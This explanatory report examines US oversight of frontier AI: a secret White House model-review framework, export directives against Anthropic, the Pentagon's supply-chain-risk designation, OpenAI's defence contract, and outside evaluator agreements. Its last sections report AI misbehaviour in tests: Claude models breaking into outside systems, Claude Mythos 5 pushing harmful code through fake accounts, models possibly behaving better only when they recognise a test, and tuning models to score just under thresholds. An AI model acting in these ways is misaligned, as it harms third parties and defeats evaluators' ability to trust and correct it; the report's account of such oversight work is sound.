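An official told Semafor that the administration finished the framework on schedule, by 1 August. The order called for agencies to design it "with AI developers", and Anthropic and OpenAI had described working with officials on the policy. But people familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August.

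OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the framework that day, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train advanced models, also sent staff. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that only participating companies would receive the details and that companies without an invitation did not know what the framework contained. The White House declined to comment.

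Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report that the framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models, whose weights anyone can download. A small company that releases such a model would want to know the limits of the exemption, for example whether it depends on price, ability or training cost. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers, which makes it harder for the companies most interested in the exemption to read its terms.

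The administration's secrecy could also undermine its own scheme. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes industry concern that companies left out of the briefing will not volunteer for a review they know little about. However, officials told companies at the briefing that they planned to promote the framework at a public event later in August.

Outsiders know even less about the trusted partners. Officials or developers have used the term for the organisations that got Mythos 5 back early, for the first users of GPT-5.6 and for future recipients under the framework. There may be one list or several. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports strong demand from companies to join the programme and confusion about how it works. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments qualify. The European Union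 declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

A separate section of the order gives some idea of who should benefit. It directs CISA to help government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain security tools. These tools can include covered frontier models "where appropriate". Such small institutions had little chance of joining Project Glasswing, so government involvement could widen access. No list or selection criteria have been published, so outsiders cannot check whether it has.

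The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release. The White House still does not appear to have published the framework.

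### Requests for publication

Five Democratic senators asked for an explanation the day before the companies' briefing. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), signed by Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, contains nine requests. The senators asked for the standards for restricting a model, the legal authority for doing so, the names of the officials responsible and the procedure for companies to submit evidence or appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, but did not request the framework document.

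Among other requests, the senators asked how agencies record officials' demands that a developer change a model, especially when the developer could face export controls if it refuses. Outsiders would find an unwritten demand of this kind almost impossible to detect, because they would see only a company announcing better safeguards.

The senators accepted that the government might have had real security concerns in June. Their main objection was that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to get. They wrote that the share price of one Chinese AI laboratory roughly doubled after the Anthropic directive. Share prices rise for many reasons, so this is weak evidence of lost customers. They made the broader and more convincing point that a hospital or bank will hesitate to depend on a model that the government can withdraw in an evening.

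A wider coalition wrote to the president on 9 September. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) had 28 signatories, ranging from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for small government, to the consumer organisation Public Citizen. They asked the administration to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts. They argued that Congress needed this information to write its own rules, and that sharing the document only with the largest companies could entrench their position. The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the White House had still not released the framework.

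### What secrecy might protect

The executive order requires the benchmark to be classified but neither requires nor forbids publication of the framework. The White House has not explained its choice, so others can only infer its reasons.

Secrecy is easiest to defend for the benchmark. A detailed set of hacking tests could reveal which attack methods the NSA considers most dangerous and which systems it worries about. A developer who knew the exact tests could also train a model to score just below the threshold while keeping most of its abilities. The identities of trusted partners may need some protection too, because a spy who wanted an unreleased model might attack the partner with the weakest security. According to Anthropic, some Glasswing participants had similar fears. Developers have trade secrets to protect in unfinished models.

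These arguments apply much less to the procedure. An attacker gains nothing useful from knowing which official makes a decision, how long a review lasts or how a company can contest the result. Fear that developers will manipulate the tests is also a poor reason to withhold general criteria from the public, since the government has briefed the developers best able to do so. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the government would conceal almost everything, including the companies covered, the evaluation criteria, the trusted partners and the reasoning behind each outcome. The administration could publicly describe the companies covered and the evaluation criteria in general terms and still keep the tests classified.

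Secrecy about individual results is harder to assess. If the NSA found that a new model could disable a particular kind of power-grid equipment, announcing this before engineers had fixed the equipment would be reckless. But secrecy would also hide a mistaken or politically motivated decision. To guard against this, cleared members of Congress or cleared staff could read the classified reasoning. The senators' offer to accept a classified annex would roughly allow this.

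### The legal authority for each step

The government used different kinds of legal authority for each of its steps, and developers had different freedom to refuse.

| Step | Form | Legal basis | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Order to one company | Export Control Reform Act and a rule on military intelligence | Civil or criminal penalties |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | Request | None needed for a request | Unknown |
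| Framework, from August | Voluntary procedure | President's general authority over agencies | No penalty in the order |

Only the directive to Anthropic was presented as binding on a developer, and its legal basis was doubtful. Commerce cited two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for this concern. But the directive applied to foreigners of every nationality, whether or not they had any link to military intelligence, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these provisions so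 broadly.

The main legal difficulty is whether using a model counts as exporting it. American rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Anyone who receives a model's weights has probably received the technology. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that an ordinary Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, and never sees the weights or the code. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that at least some legislators think the department lacks that power now.

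Commerce could reply that a model's answers can carry its abilities abroad through distillation, as Anthropic has complained. The essay in the Harvard Law Review compares such answers with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules on foreigners inside the United States exclude it. By analogy, the possibility of distillation would not make every chat a release of technology. The comparison is imperfect, because distillation can reproduce valuable abilities on a large scale without recovering the original weights, but it shows how far Commerce would have to stretch its existing rules.

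The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a different argument, that some individual answers might be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to make a controlled item. This could justify blocking certain answers, but it fits the June directive poorly because the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that they would help someone make.

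A court may never resolve these points. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the requirement a week later, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. The company also argued that a model and its outputs are "informational materials", which another export-related statute protects from government control. Thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wanted lawyers to go further and argue that the First Amendment protects the creation and use of frontier models. Ball acknowledged AI safety advocates' reasonable worry that a broad victory on this ground could also endanger milder AI regulation. Such a victory might prevent Congress from replacing the present arrangement with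 a public law.

### Licensing in all but name

The phrase "de facto licensing" comes from critics who think the government now decides when developers may release frontier models, whatever the order says. The Center for American Progress makes the argument most fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written in August by Adam Conner. Conner also wrote the October article on the framework's open questions. The organisation is a left-leaning think tank that campaigns for legislation on frontier AI, and it signed the coalition's letter.

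Conner argues that a series of steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. Officials shut down Anthropic's models, then asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and OpenAI must have had Anthropic's experience in mind when it agreed. The press then reported that the White House had given OpenAI a "green light". On this view, developers comply with requests because they know what the government can do to them. Conner warns that a president could use such a system to give one political party early access before an election, or to hold back a company while a competitor in which the president's family had invested went ahead. Conner does not claim that either has happened, and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

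The government's published position is that the framework is voluntary and that the order creates no licence requirement. Both statements describe the order accurately, but they do not cover what officials did outside it. A licensing system needs a rule against acting without permission, an authority that can grant or refuse permission, and a penalty for going ahead anyway. Anthropic faced all three for 18 days, so "de facto licensing" is too weak a description of its case. The Commerce Department imposed an actual licence requirement, although it came after the release, applied to foreign users, and has since ended.

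OpenAI's case fits the critics' description better. Officials reportedly approved its early customers and then cleared the general launch, and nobody has pointed to a law that required OpenAI to wait. But the public does not know whether anyone threatened OpenAI or whether the company expected to gain from cooperating. It had its own reasons to be careful with a model that could help hackers, and it may have thought good relations with the government were worth a two-week delay. Anthropic's continued coordination over Mythos 5 after 30 June is similar evidence of influence without a legal requirement, but the company may have continued because it had long wanted help deciding who should receive the model.

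Conner's argument is weakest where it treats the Anthropic directive as a punishment for refusing to cooperate. Anthropic says it worked with the government for weeks before the launch and let officials test Fable's safeguards. The public evidence links the directive to Amazon's report, although the Defense Department had been in a bitter legal dispute with Anthropic since February. If Anthropic's account is right, the lesson for other developers is arguably more troubling than Conner's, because a company can cooperate fully before a release and still lose its product three days later.

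The evidence for the framework itself is weaker still. Companies worried about opting in without seeing the terms evidently believed they could stay out, which would make little sense under compulsory licensing. If the reports are right, the exemption for lower-cost open models would also leave part of the market outside the system. The clearest test would be a developer that declined a review and released a covered model anyway, but no such case has become public. Outsiders might not recognise one, because the NSA's designations can also be secret.

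The critics are largely right that releases in June and July depended on official approval. This has not been shown for releases under the framework. A developer can legally challenge a formal refusal of a licence more easily than a request it has agreed to, but a customer waiting for access would notice little difference, because it would have no decision to appeal in either case.

Just Security's essay argues that the leading developers have reasons to welcome the arrangement, so describing it as government control over reluctant companies may be incomplete. The developers help choose the trusted partners, can present their products as approved by the state, and learn the rules before smaller competitors do. The essay quotes an OpenAI executive who said the company wanted mandatory evaluations because no single laboratory should make such decisions alone. Anthropic also called for a statute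 that would apply equally to all frontier developers, even while objecting to the June directive. These positions may be sincere, and public rules would remove some of the companies' current advantage. But as long as the framework stays private, a start-up has to ask the officials who wrote it, or a competitor who has read it, whether its next model will need a review.

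## Military and other government purchase contracts

Governments buy AI models as well as oversee them, and a purchase contract may forbid uses that the law allows. Two such limits in Anthropic's terms led to a public break with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In March 2026 the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the department acted lawfully.

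### What the contract controls

A government supplier's rights depend on the form of the contract, as Tillipman explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Lawfare, 2026). Most American agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard clauses and a procedure for disputes. The Pentagon can also sign "other transaction" agreements, in which the parties write their own rules on disputes and termination. In July 2025 Anthropic received one of these agreements to develop prototypes, worth up to $200 million over two years. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks separately, through software from the defence contractor Palantir, so some of the important terms were in agreements between companies.

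A permitted-use clause states what the agency may do with the model, and the developer's usage policy may add prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services within 180 days. This wording rules out prohibitions stricter than the law. Illegal uses are still excluded, but the government decides first what is legal, and a supplier that disagrees has to contest that decision afterwards.

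Technical safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, can block a request without anyone checking whether the contract allows it. Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which Tillipman reads as covering refusals and filters as well as contract terms. If a filter blocks a lawful request, it is unclear whether the filter or the permission for lawful use should prevail.

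Developers cannot enforce a limit if they do not know how the customer is using the model. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The Pentagon can check Anthropic more easily, because the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it.

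A supplier's last resort is to terminate the contract. Under the standard rules, however, a supplier in a dispute must usually keep working and claim money later, while the government can end a contract for its own convenience. Termination also does not remedy past misuse, and in Anthropic's case it might not have prevented future use either. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude running until it had a replacement.

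### Anthropic's two exclusions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that has a looser usage policy than the public one. By January 2026 the policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some kinds of intelligence collection and offensive hacking. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could select a target and launch a strike by itself. The Pentagon knew about these limits when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review.

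In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and on killing without human control. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He also said Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

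Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

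Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that relied on it, like the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even activity unrelated to defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning, Michael wrote to Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

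### One dispute under two statutes

The Pentagon relied on two laws. Section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so on 9 March Anthropic filed one case there and another in a California trial court.

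The California court suspended the measures before it on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act. The D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon could therefore still exclude Claude under the 2018 act while the other designation was on hold.

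On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising the government, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. It read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, which does not include openly insisting on contract terms. The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. The court also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

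Michael set out the government's whole justification in a four-page memo. He mainly feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied that a deployed model does not change and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either prohibition.

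On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority thought the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred using Claude in an overseas military operation had left the department unsure that the model would do what it needed. On the constitutional claims, the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, regardless of its views on AI regulation, and had promptly given it notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a risk.

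The two courts' readings of "supply chain risk" can both be correct because the statutes differ. Their views of the First Amendment and fair procedure are much harder to reconcile.

Each court is also partly right about the technology. Anthropic cannot access or change a deployed model, but it could train the model to refuse a task before delivering it. Tests can find many such refusals, though probably not every one that might matter in a war. But every developer trains its models, and in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The incidents cited against Anthropic are also fairly weak evidence. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. In another, an Anthropic executive had raised a question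 about the overseas operation with a software vendor, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would take the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

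The exclusion remains in effect for now. It covers the department's own systems and contractors' work for the department, but its practical effect may be wider. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own deal for the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February, hours after Hegseth's announcement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted the deal was "rushed". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes three red lines, against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". The parts of the contract that OpenAI published are less absolute than these red lines.

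The published text lets the department use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". It prohibits using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...". This adds little to existing rules, because it applies only where another rule already requires human control. The clause also cites a 2023 Pentagon directive that regulates autonomous weapons without banning them. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes could not loosen the limits. The published clauses give a date for the weapons directive but contain no general provision to this effect.

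OpenAI's first surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After a backlash, the company announced new wording on 2 March that forbids the department to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also forbids deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a day later that the parties had agreed to the change but had not formally signed it.

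The ban on tracking people with purchased data is the strongest part of the amendment. American agencies can often buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect, so a ban on tracking people with it could prohibit something the law allows. But the amendment's main sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws", and Tillipman thinks this probably leaves the interpretation to the Pentagon. Tillipman also worries about the word "intentionally". An analyst might ask the system to map a foreign network and receive a list of Americans in contact with it, and the parties could disagree about whether this was domestic surveillance.

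OpenAI relies more on its technical controls. It runs the model in the cloud with its own filters and monitoring, which it can update, and involves staff with security clearances. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model installed on the device, which the contract does not cover. Restricting the model to the cloud would prevent a drone from carrying it, but a weapon with a network connection could in principle take instructions from the cloud. The company therefore also depends on its filters and staff to detect such use.

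| | Anthropic, before the break | OpenAI, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Uses allowed by a special usage policy | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No deliberate surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction where other rules require human control |
| Control after delivery | None | Filters that OpenAI runs and updates |
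| Sight of the Pentagon's use | None | Monitoring, with cleared staff involved |

Anthropic had firmer prohibitions but could not check whether the Pentagon followed them. OpenAI accepted weaker wording but says it can verify compliance. Its approach could protect people better in practice if the Pentagon lets it block requests. Altman was cautious about whether it would, telling staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

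### Drafts and blacked-out pages

In September 2026, The Intercept published more than 400 pages of documents on the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It had obtained them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. All four companies had signed prototype deals in July 2025.

Under these deals, the companies advise the Pentagon on AI strategy and forecast the risks of future models, and they may receive briefings on military missions and threats. They can therefore influence the policies of a customer that is deciding what to buy from them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that letting companies assess their own products' risks was a conflict of interest. The Pentagon has reason to ask the companies, since few outsiders know what the next models will be able to do, but it could also get a second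 opinion.

One document describes special OpenAI "Mission Models", with "minimal refusal rates", for national security work. The document is labelled version P00003 of the contract, and a separate paper signed by both sides on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version with that number. OpenAI says the document was an earlier draft, and that it rejected the phrase and has never agreed to such language. The Pentagon says the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

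The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this account. The news site had asked only for final documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, retracted this hours later, and eventually said it was not final. Neither side has released the text they say replaced it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the document was a draft. Even if it was, it suggests the Pentagon wanted a model that would rarely refuse, in keeping with Hegseth's January memo.

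The version dated 27 February has the same heading for this work, but the government blacked out everything beneath it, along with a whole section called "System Oversight". OpenAI's claim to control its own filters might be easier to judge if that section were public. The readable parts show that OpenAI's engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including military commands. The documents released so far for Google and xAI have no oversight section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks.

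OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use its services without a new agreement. This promise is not in the amended contract wording that OpenAI quoted, so it is unclear how far it binds the Pentagon. The Intercept reported that an OpenAI executive, replying to a critic, said she was not obliged to share contract language.

### What the government can withhold

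The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to request records from federal agencies, subject to nine exemptions. The first exemption protects properly classified information. Courts can review a classification but usually defer to the agency on whether disclosure would harm national security. Disclosing a contract clause about a secret operation might reveal the operation, but disclosing a general rule about surveillance of Americans seems less likely to help an enemy.

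The fourth exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from a company or other outsider. The Supreme Court broadened it in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked how much each shop took in food stamps. Lower courts had generally let agencies withhold such figures only if publication was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government received it with an assurance of privacy.

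A developer can meet this standard fairly easily for its prices or filter design, because it keeps both secret from everyone. The exemption fits less well with a promise by the Pentagon about its own conduct, because the two sides negotiated that promise and the government did not simply obtain it from the developer. A 2016 amendment also generally requires agencies to foresee harm from disclosure before they withhold a record. Anyone who wants to test these arguments has to sue, as The Intercept did, and may wait a long time.

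Litigation over the Anthropic dispute has revealed more. The government filed its entire record of the section 3252 decision on the California court's public docket, including Michael's memo and months of emails with Amodei. This did no evident harm to national security, which casts some doubt on how much of the other contracts needs to be secret. But the papers became public only because the two sides fell out. Google and xAI reached agreements with the Pentagon, so nobody has had a reason to submit those agreements to a court.

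### Who should set the limits

Tillipman calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and considers it "profoundly inadequate". Unlike a statute, a contract needs no public debate, and its parties can amend it at any time. OpenAI's surveillance terms changed within days, and Altman announced the change on social media. Public pressure helped improve the terms. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and some users were boycotting ChatGPT. But the public could object only to the few clauses it was shown, and only after the deal was made.

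Competition weakens contractual limits further. If one developer refuses to help with a lawful form of surveillance, the Pentagon can turn to another, so the most permissive supplier with an adequate model effectively sets the limit. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic's terms in much the same way. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used.

The government argues that elected officials and the courts already set the limits, and that a supplier should not add its own. Hegseth said Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, a commander needs to know in advance what a tool will do and should not have to call the supplier during an attack. Amodei is not an elected official, and another chief executive might impose limits that Anthropic's supporters would hate, such as forbidding the use of a model to defend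 a particular ally.

This is a strong argument against letting a developer rule on individual operations. It is less persuasive against limits agreed in advance, such as the two exclusions the Pentagon had accepted from Anthropic. Anthropic had no technical means to stop or even detect a prohibited use. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, the company did want a say over exceptions, but only within the two prohibited areas. The argument also supports switching to another supplier better than it supports the penalties. Anthropic's lawyer made this point to the appeals judges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In the California case, the government replied that ending its own purchases would not address Claude's use in subcontractors' products. The court there noted that ordinary procurement rules already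 restrict subcontracts with excluded companies.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether existing law protects people well enough. If it does, "all lawful uses" is a real limit and Anthropic's exclusions added little. Supporting Anthropic, the civil liberties organisations ACLU and CDT (2026) argued that the law does not adequately protect Americans when agencies apply AI to huge collections of personal data. If they are right, contracts are providing protections that the law lacks, but unreliably. Khlaaf, like the government, is uncomfortable with companies making decisions about warfare that properly belong to the state, but is also alarmed by models that rarely refuse requests. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions, which would address the objection to unelected executives deciding them and make the limits harder to change.

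### Standard clauses for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has proposed similar rules for civilian contracts. Its draft clause, as Tillipman described it in March 2026, would require suppliers to permit use for "any lawful" government purpose. It would also prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

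The experience of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention shows why an agency might want to ban refusals based on a developer's discretionary policies. Scientists who study dangerous diseases cannot do their jobs with a model that refuses their questions as dangerous. But where no law requires them, a developer's safeguards against biological weapons are also discretionary, so a blanket ban could remove protection against a rogue employee or a stolen password along with the unnecessary obstacles. Developers' vetted-access programmes address the problem more precisely by relaxing particular safeguards for approved people and purposes.

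A separate presidential order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to require in their contracts that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral. If an agency terminates a contract because the supplier failed to comply and did not fix the problem, the supplier must pay for removing the model. Both American clauses mainly protect the government as a customer.

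The European Union's model contractual clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in 2025, include duties on human oversight and record-keeping, and require the supplier to help the public body explain how the system reached a decision. The clauses are voluntary, and enforcing them is up to the public body. Someone whose benefits claim was rejected with the help of an AI system would normally need a right under other law to demand that explanation.

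## Agreements with outside testers and auditors

Developers make claims about their models that customers cannot check, such as claims about how well a filter works or how likely a model is to evade supervision. Outside evaluators can check some of these claims, but most serious tests need the developer's cooperation. The agreement that gives evaluators access usually also limits what they can publish.

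### What a testing agreement has to settle

The parties first have to agree on what the evaluator will test for and which version of the model they will use. An evaluator measuring dangerous abilities usually wants the safeguards switched off, because a model may refuse a task that it is able to do.

Developers and outside testers also need to agree on who is responsible if a test harms a third party. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth after assembling more transcripts for an outside review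 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

The depth and length of access determine what an evaluator can find. A tester who can only send prompts may miss abilities that appear after fine-tuning. A tester who receives the model shortly before release has little time to repeat a surprising result, and the developer has little time to act on it. "Embedded" evaluators, a newer arrangement, work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and speak directly to staff.

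Payment can compromise an evaluator's independence. METR says it does not charge developers for evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

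Confidentiality clauses protect trade secrets and details that would help attackers. A developer may also ask to read the evaluator's draft, redact parts of it or veto publication. METR's public report on its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. METR's Lucas Sato said none of these redactions affected its conclusions, and that this kind of review was reasonable for a public document not meant as formal oversight.

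### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute both test models under voluntary agreements. Neither has the legal power to demand access, which the European Commission now has.

The US centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the US and British institutes published results of their joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

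The centre's priorities then changed. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) notes that its mandate since 2025 has focused on national security, including vulnerabilities and hostile influence in adversaries' AI systems. In autumn 2025 the centre published an unfavourable assessment of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, for which it needed no agreement because anyone can download the models.

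In May 2026 several large companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the US government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Officials have reportedly told the centre to stop issuing public assessments, though this is unconfirmed. If they have, the developer and the government would still see the results of a pre-release test, but the model's customers would have to rely on the developer's account.

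The British institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025 and published a report on the trends it found. It says it will release only some of its results and withhold proprietary and security-sensitive details, but it publishes unfavourable findings about named models. In one of its tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code past a real software developer and applied pressure through accounts under false identities, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognised that they were in a test. That disagreement matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the newer models, but an evaluator that needed the AI company's approval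 for its text might have had to leave it out.

### What METR saw and what it could print

METR's reviews of Anthropic show in unusual detail how the terms of access affect what the public learns. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR received a version with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report, asked more than two dozen questions and judged the redactions against four criteria.

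Two months later, METR (2026) openly criticized another Anthropic report, on the risk that its models could automate research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered too small and coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had emerged since the model's release. METR expected Anthropic to revise its report, so it published reviews of both the original and the planned revision, with an appendix on how they differed.

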